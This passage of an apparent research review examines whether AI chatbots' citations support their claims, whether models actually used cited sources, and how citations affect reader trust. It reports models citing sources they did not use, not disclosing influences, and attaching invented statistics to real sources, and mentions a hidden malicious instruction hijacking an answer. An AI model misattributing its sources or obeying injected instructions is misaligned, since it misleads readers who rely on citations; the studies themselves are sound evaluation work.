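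The researchers then varied how many times two of the models could use their tools while preparing a report. The table shows the share of citations that supported the facts.

| Maximum tool uses | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every depth, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant. The researchers think that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine.

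The scoring rule may also cause some of the drop. When several sentences without citations come before a cited one, the software assigns the citation to all of them. If more searching leads a model to write longer passages between citations, each cited page must support more sentences, including the model's own conclusions. The score would then fall even if the model read its sources just as accurately.

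The paper describes 130 questions, but its main results may come from only 30 per model. The share of questions for which each model produced valid citations is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%. Thirty questions would be enough to show the gap between relevance and support, but not to rank models that are a few points apart.

### Where research agents lose the support

A research agent is often a team of several agents. A searcher finds and summarizes pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced unsupported sentences back through three open-source systems of this kind, comparing what each agent wrote with what it had received. They found four types of error:

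- The agent's input does not support the sentence, which they call a hallucination.
- The sentence relies on input that had no citation.
- The sentence has no citation, although the input did.
- The sentence has some of the citations it needs but not all.

Only the first type could be fabrication, because in the others the system had some basis for the sentence but did not pass on the source. The last column of the table is a rough estimate, the share of unsupported sentences multiplied by the share of errors that are hallucinations.

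| System | Citation recall | Errors that are hallucinations | Estimated share of sentences with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

MS-Agent has half the citation recall of AI-Q but may well fabricate less. Some of its reports cite the system's internal notes instead of the original documents, so readers can't check the cited sentences, but that doesn't make them false. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, repeatedly attached an invented statistic to a real source that did not contain it. Low recall can therefore reflect either bad record-keeping or fabrication, and comparing systems on recall alone would miss the difference.

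Agents that worked from one document at a time made few mistakes. Only 3.8% of the passages that AI-Q's searcher copied from single pages were misleading or unclear out of context. AI-Q's researcher, which combines several documents, made errors in 70.8% of its sentences. The difference is only partly due to the task, because the researcher also runs on a small model. Many of the researcher's mistakes evidently never reached AI-Q's final reports, since 84.7% of the errors there started with the orchestrator, which had a much lower error rate.

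Hirsch and colleagues also tested a stricter demand for citations. They told AI-Q's orchestrator "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" and compared the reports on the same 50 questions. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% and precision from 87.6% to 91.0%, while a separate score for report quality stayed the same. Giving the orchestrator the original passages instead of the researcher's notes raised recall by about the same amount, and precision to 94.1%. These gains could be due to chance, since the standard errors on recall are three to four points.

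### Whether supported claims are more accurate

All these audits measure whether cited sources support an answer's claims. For citations to reduce fabrication, supported claims should also be true more often than unsupported ones.

Amani and colleagues tested this in the conversations users had donated. They split the chatbots' answers into claims and looked for support for each claim in the citations attached to it, the other pages cited in the answer, and search results the chatbot had seen but not cited. A model with web search then rated how factual each claim was on a scale from 1 to 5.

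| Chatbot | Attached citation | Another citation | Uncited search result | No support found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.47 | 3.35 | 3.33 | 2.84 |
| Claude | 3.92 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.31 |
| Grok | 4.40 | 4.35 | 4.26 | 3.40 |
| DeepSeek | 4.17 | 4.31 | 4.16 | 3.92 |

Claims without support scored lowest on every platform, although the difference for Claude could be due to chance. This is much stronger evidence for the value of search than for the value of citations, because claims that rested on an uncited search result scored nearly as high as those with a citation. Most of the benefit seems to come from finding a source, whether or not the chatbot cites it. The rating method may also favour supported claims, because a judge that searches the web can more easily confirm something already on a web page.

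Amani and colleagues sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to four current models. Whenever a model searched, they had it answer the same prompt again with search switched off, so they could compare the two answers.

| Model | Prompts on which it searched | Factuality with search | Factuality without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| Grok 4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
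| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Search improved three of the models and made Claude slightly worse. Claude searched most often, so it may have searched on many questions it could already answer. This is at best a partial explanation, because Grok searched almost as often and still improved.

These ratings are not very reliable. Three people rated the factuality of 30 answers and were usually within one point of each other, but by a stricter measure their agreement was about at the level of chance. The model judge came within one point of their median rating in 67% of cases. A half-point gap averaged over hundreds of answers is probably meaningful, but it can't be converted into a number of false claims.

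OpenAI reports that in ChatGPT conversations with browsing on, about 4.5% of claims by GPT-5's reasoning version were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. Both models could browse, so these figures show improvement between models, not the effect of search.

### How far to trust the judges

Most of these audits use a language model to judge whether the cited sources support the answer. The table compares three of these judges with people who did the same task.

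| Audit | Sample | Judge agreed with people | People agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (2024 version) | 284 pairs | 88.0% | 85.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | over 120 claims | 87.9% | 92.5% |
| Amani and colleagues | 30 examples | 93.1% | 78.2% |

A judge can seem better than a person in such a table because researchers compare it with the majority view of several people, which is more consistent than any one person's view. In the medical audit, each doctor agreed with the majority 90% to 95% of the time, but these figures are inflated because each doctor's own vote counted towards the majority.

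Agreement was lower when the judge also had to identify the type of error. Hirsch and colleagues' method chose from six labels and matched people's choices for 76% of 50 sentences. *Cited but Not Verified* describes a review of between 50 and 100 judgements to adjust its judge but reports no agreement rate, so the judge's accuracy is unknown.

Wu and colleagues asked doctors to review 110 cases in which SourceCheckup had found no support for a statement from GPT-4 with search, and the doctors agreed with it in 105. Wrongly rejected statements therefore explain little of the 31% of statements that SourceCheckup found unsupported. This review cannot show how many unsupported statements SourceCheckup accepted.

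A judge's verdicts also depend on how much of the source it reads. Fan and colleagues compared their judge, which opens full documents, with an older one that reads only the short extracts in search results. The older judge agreed with people on 81.8% of claims, about six percentage points less than the newer one. An extract may leave out the relevant passage, so the judge can reject claims that the full page supports.

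Web pages also change after the model has read them. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, two reviewers judged each page as it stood on the day they looked, without systematically using archived copies. Edits made in the meantime could cause a good citation to fail or a bad one to pass. Hirsch and colleagues avoided this problem by using the text that each system had saved when it ran. Outside auditors of commercial products seldom have such a record, and some cannot open the links at all, which is why Fan and colleagues had to leave out Gemini with search.

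Even a check that makes no errors about whether a source supports a claim would miss that the source is unreliable. For example, a page that sells a supplement may fully support a sentence about how well the supplement works. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, on health misinformation, treats whether a source is adequate as a separate question from whether it exists and whether it supports the claim. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim to the reliability of its source.

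### Scores that reward saying less

A model can raise its citation scores without becoming more reliable. In the clinic example, leaving out the last two statements would raise both recall and precision to 100%, but the reader would learn less. Adding three trivial statements with good citations, such as "The clinic has a website", would raise recall from 50% to 71%, even though both unsupported statements would remain. Wu and colleagues point out that a system could get a perfect score by quoting known sources word for word.

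Fan and colleagues judged five randomly chosen claims from each answer so that a model would gain nothing by making fewer claims. A model can still fill its answers with claims that are easy to support.

Reporting how much correct information the answers contain is more useful. OpenAI reported 7.2 correct claims per answer for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 7.7 for o3. GPT-5 made about a third as many errors per claim while giving nearly as many correct claims, so its lower error rate did not come mainly from saying less.

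## Tests of whether the model used the source it cites

Researchers test whether a model used the source it cites by changing the documents, running the model again and comparing the answers and citations from the two runs. They do this because they cannot tell from the finished text alone.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

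- The cited document was among those the model had in front of it.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document causally affected the statement.

An auditor can check the first two conditions by reading, but not the third. In the paper's example about the capital of Germany, the answer and citation look identical whether the model read "Berlin" in the document or already knew the answer. A second document says only that Berlin has the best nightlife. Citing that one would suggest that the model had merely looked for the word "Berlin".

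Two testable predictions follow from the definition. If someone alters the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its answer or fall back on other evidence. If someone adds irrelevant material to the context and the answer stays the same, the citation should also stay the same.

### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested the second prediction by planting words:

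1. The model answers a question from several passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one example, they asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

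The original test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. Wallat and colleagues ran a compressed version of the model on questions from Natural Questions, with five Wikipedia passages per question. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it had identified that passage as relevant but not cited it, and in 55% when it had cited the passage for something else. When the passage came from a random document, the model cited it in 12% of cases.

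These figures show how often a planted phrase can attract a citation. They do not measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful, although the paper's abstract suggests that up to 57% are. In the Heath Ledger example, the model's first citation may well have been faithful.

### Subtracting what happens without planting

A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan ran a control without those words and subtracted its citation rate. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, next to the original results, which have no control.

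| Altered passage | Command R+, Natural Questions | Qwen, Natural Questions | Qwen, QAMPARI | Qwen, HAGRID | Qwen, RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 57% | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Cited for another sentence | 55% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 19.7% | 10.6% |
| From another question or a random document | 12% | 10.8% | 4.4% | 7.6% | 2.1% |

For uncited passages, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model repeats its original answer because it always picked the most likely next token. Subtracting the control rate therefore doesn't change the first row.

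The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. When Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation to the altered passage anywhere in the answer, the raw rate was 79% to 90%, but the rate without planting was 100% because they had selected passages the model already cited. The table uses a stricter count, which includes only citations attached to the matching sentence. Only RAGTruth had enough questions of this type for a reliable estimate.

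### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

Besides the control, the two studies differ in their models and planted words. Command R+ is about 15 times as large as Qwen2.5-7B, and by standard procedure it drafts an answer without citations before writing one with them. Wallat and colleagues mostly planted short names or concepts, while Khan and Bhuyan planted the four consecutive words with the most letters.

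The two studies also counted different cases. Wallat and colleagues included only re-runs in which the original statement reappeared, which happened 63% to 70% of the time, whereas Khan and Bhuyan included every case. If the excluded re-runs counted as failures to move the citation, the 57% in the original study would fall to between 36% and 40%, so the difference in counting explains only part of the gap.

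The number of citations allowed probably explains more. Command R+ could cite several passages for the same few words, so it could add the altered passage without dropping the original. Qwen had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so it could cite the altered passage only in place of the original. The similar results for unrelated passages, 12% and 10.8%, would fit this explanation if a model that can add citations mostly adds on-topic passages. Nobody has tested this by changing only the citation rule.

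### Rewarding correct answers does not fix citations

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The agents earned reward mainly for correct final answers. If learning to answer correctly also taught the agents to cite honestly, planted words should have moved their citations less often.

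The agents showed no detectable improvement over the original model. Across the four datasets, their rates differed from the original model's by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points. The only statistically significant difference was that an agent called R-Search did worse on RAGTruth, moving its citation in 5.9% of cases, compared with 2.9% for the original model. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. Khan and Bhuyan also gave every model the same five passages and did not let the agents search, although their developers had trained them to search.

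### Changing a fact in the documents

The other prediction, that altering a fact should alter the answer, tests memory more directly. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced a date or number in every retrieved passage with a false one and asked the question again. A model that repeats the false value must have taken it from the passages, while one that gives the original value must have remembered it. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967. When they dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model still answered 1977 and cited three of the passages.

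| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Passage answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited passages about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages, so a citation in one of their answers is almost no evidence that the model used the passage.

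How often a model appears to answer from memory depends on how the researchers edit the passages. Abbas and colleagues at first left the passages' titles unchanged, so a model could read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when they moved dates by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so the smallest edits probably give the fairest estimate.

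In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model did better than either choice by reporting the false value from the passages and warning that it looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages, but such a warning is more useful to a reader than a citation alone.

They also conclude that checking whether the cited passage supports the answer cannot detect answers from memory, because the model picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This argument is sound for ordinary documents, but their experiment does not show it. After the edit, the cited passages contradicted the remembered answers, and a careful reader would have noticed the contradiction. The small language models they used as checkers did no better than chance, which mainly shows that those checkers are bad at spotting a changed date.

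### Removing passages

A third method removes part of the context and measures how much less likely the original statement becomes:

```
effect of a passage = log P(statement | all passages)
                    − log P(statement | all passages except this one)
```

Suppose a model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.8 with a passage and 0.1 without it. The passage's effect is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. If the model can already produce the answer without the passage, the probability might fall only to 0.7, and the effect would be about 0.1.

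Removing one passage at a time can miss the model's use of a fact that appears in two places, because the model can still read the other copy. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) instead removes random sets of sentences. It records the probability of the model's statement each time, then fits a simple formula that gives every sentence a weight for its effect on that probability. Most weights are zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. When a malicious instruction hidden in a document took over the answer, the method gave that instruction the highest weight more than 95% of the time.

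ContextCite was much less useful for detecting answers from memory, doing no better than chance when Abbas and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B. They used their edited passages to decide which answers came from memory. The results probably disagreed because removing a passage tests whether the model would have given the same answer without it, while editing the passage tests whether the model would have followed it if it had said something else.

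The removal and editing tests gave very different results for the same model. Without any passages, it could still produce the right value for 220 of 425 claims, so by a strict removal test about half of its claims did not depend on the passages. But it followed the edited passage in 191 of those 220 cases, and by the editing test only 8% of all its claims came from memory. "Causally affected" in the definition of a faithful citation could mean either kind of dependence, so a reported rate of unfaithful citations is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which one they tested.

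A removal test can also exaggerate influence. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes an answer with two correct citations. Removing one of the cited passages made little difference, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the output. But the paper measures influence mostly by how many words of the answer change, so rewording alone would count. The cut-off for calling a passage influential is also normally the median score, which labels about half of the passages influential whatever the model does.

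Developers can also use the removal of cited text to train models. *SelfCite* (2025) describes a reward that is high when the model is likely to produce a statement from the cited sentences alone and unlikely to produce it when those sentences are removed from the context. Unlike a reward for correct answers, this one depends directly on which sentences the model cites.

### Larger models and what they disclose

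The editing tests used models with at most 14 billion parameters. The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, but it may not keep rising in much larger models. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered mostly from prior knowledge when the retrieved passages were noisy. However, its evidence is low support scores, which cannot show where an answer came from.

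In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ran a removal test on eleven leading models, using a user's suggestions instead of documents. They added a remark such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure" to a question and required the model to end its reply with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on. They then asked the question four times without the remark. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the remark but at most once in the four runs without it. The table shows six of the models.

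| Model | Credited an influential suggestion | Credited a suggestion that made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |

Most of the models did not acknowledge something that had influenced their answers. An unfaithful citation is the opposite error, since it credits a source that had no influence. Models may also acknowledge documents and users at different rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited a user's suggestion in 8% of the cases where it influenced the answer, compared with 92% for an answer key in its instructions. When Zhou and colleagues gave a web search result to Qwen3-8B, a small model, it credited the result in 94% of cases where the result influenced its answer and 49% where it did not. This test is closer to citation, but they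 did not run it on the leading models.

Training can improve this kind of disclosure. Zhou and colleagues used the re-runs to correct the final line of each reply, then trained small models on the corrected replies. On science questions with misleading passages, Qwen3-8B's accuracy in reporting whether the passage had influenced it rose from 66% to between 77% and 84% (chance is 50%). Rewarding correct answers did not improve citations in Khan and Bhuyan's test, so models may need separate training in honest attribution.

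### Does the planting test measure memory or word matching?

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge an alternative explanation for their results: a model that cites a passage containing the planted words may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. They always put the planted words at the end of the passage, so some models may just favour text in that position.

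The test also cannot show that an answer came from memory. Qwen may have read Heath Ledger's name in the passage about him, then cited the cartoon summary because it contained the same words. In that case, the passage did inform the answer, and only the citation is wrong.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activity from one run into the other to see what made the model add a citation. The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. Its representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Citing may therefore be partly separate from answering, although van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers.

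However, word matching cannot be the whole explanation, because the same words were better at attracting citations in retrieved passages than in unrelated ones on all four of Khan and Bhuyan's datasets. The planting test is best read as a test of whether superficial changes can move a citation. The editing test is better evidence about memory, and it gives rates of 1% to 16% for small models.

### Is a supporting source enough?

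For a simple fact, it doesn't matter which source the model used, as long as the cited one supports the statement. A reader who opens the page and finds the fact there has good reason to believe it, however the model produced it. People often remember a fact first and look up a reference later, and that doesn't make the reference any worse.

A supporting citation is less convincing when the evidence is mixed. Suppose a model learned in training that a drug is safe, and is then given five studies, four of which report serious side effects. If it answers from memory and then looks for a study that agrees, it will cite the fifth. That study supports the statement, but the answer leaves out the other four.

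Documents may also change after a model has learned their contents. If a hospital lowers the recommended dose in its guideline, a model that answers from memory may give the old dose and cite the new guideline. Readers will notice the error only if they open the guideline. The smallest edits that Abbas and colleagues made resemble such an update, and the two models they tested this way kept the old value in 4.6% and 8.5% of cases.

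Knowing which text influenced an answer also helps explain errors. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, if a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, a search for supporting text may find nothing. A removal test can find the sentence that the model misread.

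## Experiments on how readers respond to citations

A citation lets readers check whether the source supports the answer, but it may also increase trust among readers who never open the source. Researchers have studied both effects by showing people AI answers with and without citations. Most asked how much people trusted an answer or how accurate it seemed. A few also counted how often people accepted wrong answers, which is a better test of whether citations disguise fabrication.

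### Trusting a number in brackets

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each group's answers had zero, one or five citations. Depending on the group, these were either relevant, linking to web pages that a Google search had found for the answer, or random, taken from searches for other participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a bracketed number, and participants could see the web address only by hovering over it.

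Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations could easily be due to chance. The gain of about 0.4 points from having any citation is small compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was more than two points.

The paper's analysis does not establish the abstract's claim that the increase "held true even when the citations were random". After adjustment for demographics, answers with relevant citations scored 0.39 points higher than answers without citations, and answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with relevant ones. Answers with random citations therefore scored only 0.13 points higher than those with none, and a rough calculation from the group sizes gives a margin of error of about 0.2 points. The paper directly compares random citations with no citations only for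 cases where participants had checked the random citations. Those answers averaged 7.55, slightly less than answers with no citations (p = 0.38).

The design supports a different and perhaps more worrying conclusion, that most of the extra trust came from the presence of citation numbers and not from the pages behind them. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, or 9.77%. In the other 90%, they saw only the numbers, so random and relevant citations looked the same.

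This also makes the gap between random and relevant citations hard to explain. Checked answers with random citations scored roughly 0.7 points below the average for relevant citations, but there were too few of them to account for even 0.1 of the 0.27-point gap. Trust in the answers that followed a check did not fall significantly either. The rest of the gap may reflect who was in each group, since 87 people saw random citations and 110 saw relevant ones. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, which makes chance differences between groups look more significant than they are. The main effect of citations is less certain for the same reason.

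People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Ding and colleagues think that people check when they are already suspicious, but finding an irrelevant web address could also lower someone's trust rating. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it did not randomly assign people to check.

Ding and colleagues also did not record whether the answers were true. If most of them were, the extra trust did little harm.

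### False citations and source icons

Li and Aral (2025) tested false citations more directly in a preregistered experiment with a sample representative of the US population. Links and citations raised trust in AI search answers even when those references were wrong or hallucinated. This is stronger evidence than Ding and colleagues' that a citation can make an answer more credible without supporting it.

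The effect does not appear in every experiment. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were wrong. One advised watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose five times too high for a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw source icons under the answer, some saw a statement of the chatbot's confidence, and some saw neither.

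Showing source icons did not significantly raise perceived accuracy or trust compared with showing nothing. But each of those two groups had only about 500 people, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Ding and colleagues found. A row of icons in a screenshot is also a weaker signal than a citation attached to a particular sentence.

Participants were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 and incorrect ones at 3.63. The researchers also marked some answers as high or low confidence, regardless of whether they were correct. Participants rated the high-confidence answers at 3.77 and the low-confidence ones at 3.62, so the confidence signal affected their ratings about as much as correctness did.

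The effect of citations on trust may also depend on the kind of question. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people compared the same pair of answers before and after researchers added an explanation. Naming the sources raised trust more than the other forms of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored sources when the question was subjective.

### How often people check

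Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American users, and 94.7% said they verified some AI answers but not all. Only 14 people said they always did.

Studies that record readers' behavior find that they seldom interact with citations. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) tracked people using several chatbots. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, where people hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Satisfaction stayed high, even for systems with less accurate references, such as Qwen.

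A longer list of citations may encourage checking. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 58% of the people who saw five citations checked at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Part of this difference could be accidental, because a mouse is more likely to pass over one of five citation numbers than over a single number. A check also meant only seeing a web address. People could tell from the address if a page was on the wrong topic, but not whether a relevant page supported the answer.

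Interviews suggest why people don't look further. One person told Warren and colleagues that a link makes it seem as if the chatbot "actually went in and did research". That person took the link as a record of how the chatbot produced its answer, but the chatbot may have answered from memory. Another person admitted to skipping the sources when in a rush.

For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy, but participants felt no need to check them. When they did check a fact, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used. Doing so can reveal a misquotation, but not an error in the source.

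### When sources help people catch errors

Sources can also make people less likely to accept a wrong answer. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI called Theta. They varied whether the answer was correct, whether it had an explanation, and whether it had clickable sources.

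| Added to the answer | Reliance on correct answers | Reliance on incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Clickable sources | Rose, but less than with an explanation | Fell |

This seems to conflict with Li and Aral's result, but the two studies used different sources. Kim and colleagues took theirs from real ChatGPT and Perplexity answers, so participants who clicked could find useful evidence, which an invented link would not provide. Their participants also had a question to answer, which gave them more reason to check the sources than someone who is only rating an answer.

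However, people who saw sources, an explanation or both were more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask follow-up questions. A smooth explanation made people more likely to rely on a wrong answer, whereas one that contradicted itself made them less likely to do so. A model that writes more consistent prose could therefore remove a useful warning without becoming more accurate.

Two other studies suggest that showing readers the evidence helps them judge claims. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people rated hallucinated content as less accurate when they saw web search results alongside it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that open a small window showing the steps of a data analysis. People tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. They rated incorrect claims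 as less accurate with the citations than with either no explanation or the code behind the claim. The researchers think the window was easier to understand than the code.

These results fit with Ding and colleagues' if the effect depends on how much of the evidence people see. A bare citation number mostly shows that a source is supposed to exist, while a window with the relevant passage or calculation lets the reader compare it with the claim. Such a window would also tend to expose a fabricated reference, because there would be no passage to display.

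### Explanations and reasoning traces

Many chatbots explain their answers or show a reasoning trace, the text a model writes to work through a question before it answers. Like citations, these explanations and traces can look like evidence that the answer is sound.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the explanations but usually could not solve the problems. Each judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

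| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 56.2% |

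Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They describe reasoning traces and one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative.

Their figures support a weaker conclusion. The arguments for and against produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which is an advantage when wrong answers do serious harm. But readers judged answers correctly just as often with reasoning traces. Compared with a bare answer, the traces raised acceptance of correct answers by nearly 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones. Even the one-sided argument widened the gap between acceptance of correct and wrong answers.

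The paper also measures "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% for bare answers, 43.9% for the one-sided argument, and 40.9% for the arguments for and against.

Each group made about 200 judgements, so all of these rankings are uncertain, and the difference between 53.8% and 60.4% could be due to chance. The main text reports no significance tests. Arguments against an answer are a promising addition, but this experiment is too small to show that they work better than a reasoning trace.

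The helpfulness ratings are a better reason to worry about persuasion. People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 36% of the time when they did not, but their judgements were right less often when they found it helpful (56% compared with 67%). People chose these ratings themselves, so the trace may not have caused the difference. Still, feeling that they had understood the AI's reasoning was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct.

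*Seeing the reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, with 68 people, that varied whether the model's stated reasons were correct and how certain they sounded. Correct reasons raised trust and made people more likely to take the AI's advice, so participants were not judging by appearance alone. Expressions of certainty also increased both trust and advice-taking, while expressions of uncertainty reduced them.

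### Tables, JSON and other formatting

Very few experiments seem to have tested whether people believe a claim more when it appears in a table or a form instead of a paragraph. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) notes that few user studies have compared even the different kinds of tools designed to help people check an answer.

The closest experiments varied how an interface presents supporting information, but not the format of the answer itself. Sun and colleagues showed the model's reasons immediately, after a delay or only on request, and found no significant difference. Warren and colleagues showed the chatbot's confidence as a label, a percentage or a speech bubble, and found small differences.

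Formatting can reduce misplaced trust if it shows readers how reliable the information is. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found that people relied too much on an AI search tool when it was wrong. In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting helped participants detect the errors and make better decisions.

A structured format may well make an invented value more believable, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. The experiments on output formats showed that a structured format can remove visible signs of trouble, such as broken JSON or a word like "probably", which gives readers less reason to be suspicious. To measure the effect of the layout itself, researchers would have to show people the same false statement in prose, in a table and in JSON.

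### Models as readers

Developers now use language models to review other models' answers, so models read citations too. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tests how citations affect a model's judgement of a claim. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, contains 220,564 prompts on general knowledge, science, law and medicine. It pairs true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, each consisting of an author, a venue and a year. A separate model with access to the correct labels checked the responses for hallucination.

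The table shows how adding a fabricated citation changed the error rate of seven models.

| Model | Rise in errors on true claims | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3 points | Fell |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.6 points | Fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points | Fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 points | Rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 3.8 points | Rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.7 points | Rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.2 points | No clear change |

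Khurana and colleagues attribute the errors on true claims to "authority pressure", but this does not fit the first three models very well. An error on a true claim roughly means that the model rejected it, and an error on a false claim that the model accepted it. With a fabricated citation, these models rejected more claims of both kinds, which looks more like suspicion than deference. Claude's errors rose by 15 points on true claims but fell by 6.5 on false ones, so with equal numbers of each, its overall error rate would rise by only about four points.

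A reviewing model that finds a cited paper does not exist should treat the citation as suspect. If the statement it was meant to support is true, that statement needs a new reference, and rejecting it would be a second error.

The paper says that every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations. But by its own figures, Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24% of those claims and on 42% of false claims with no citation.

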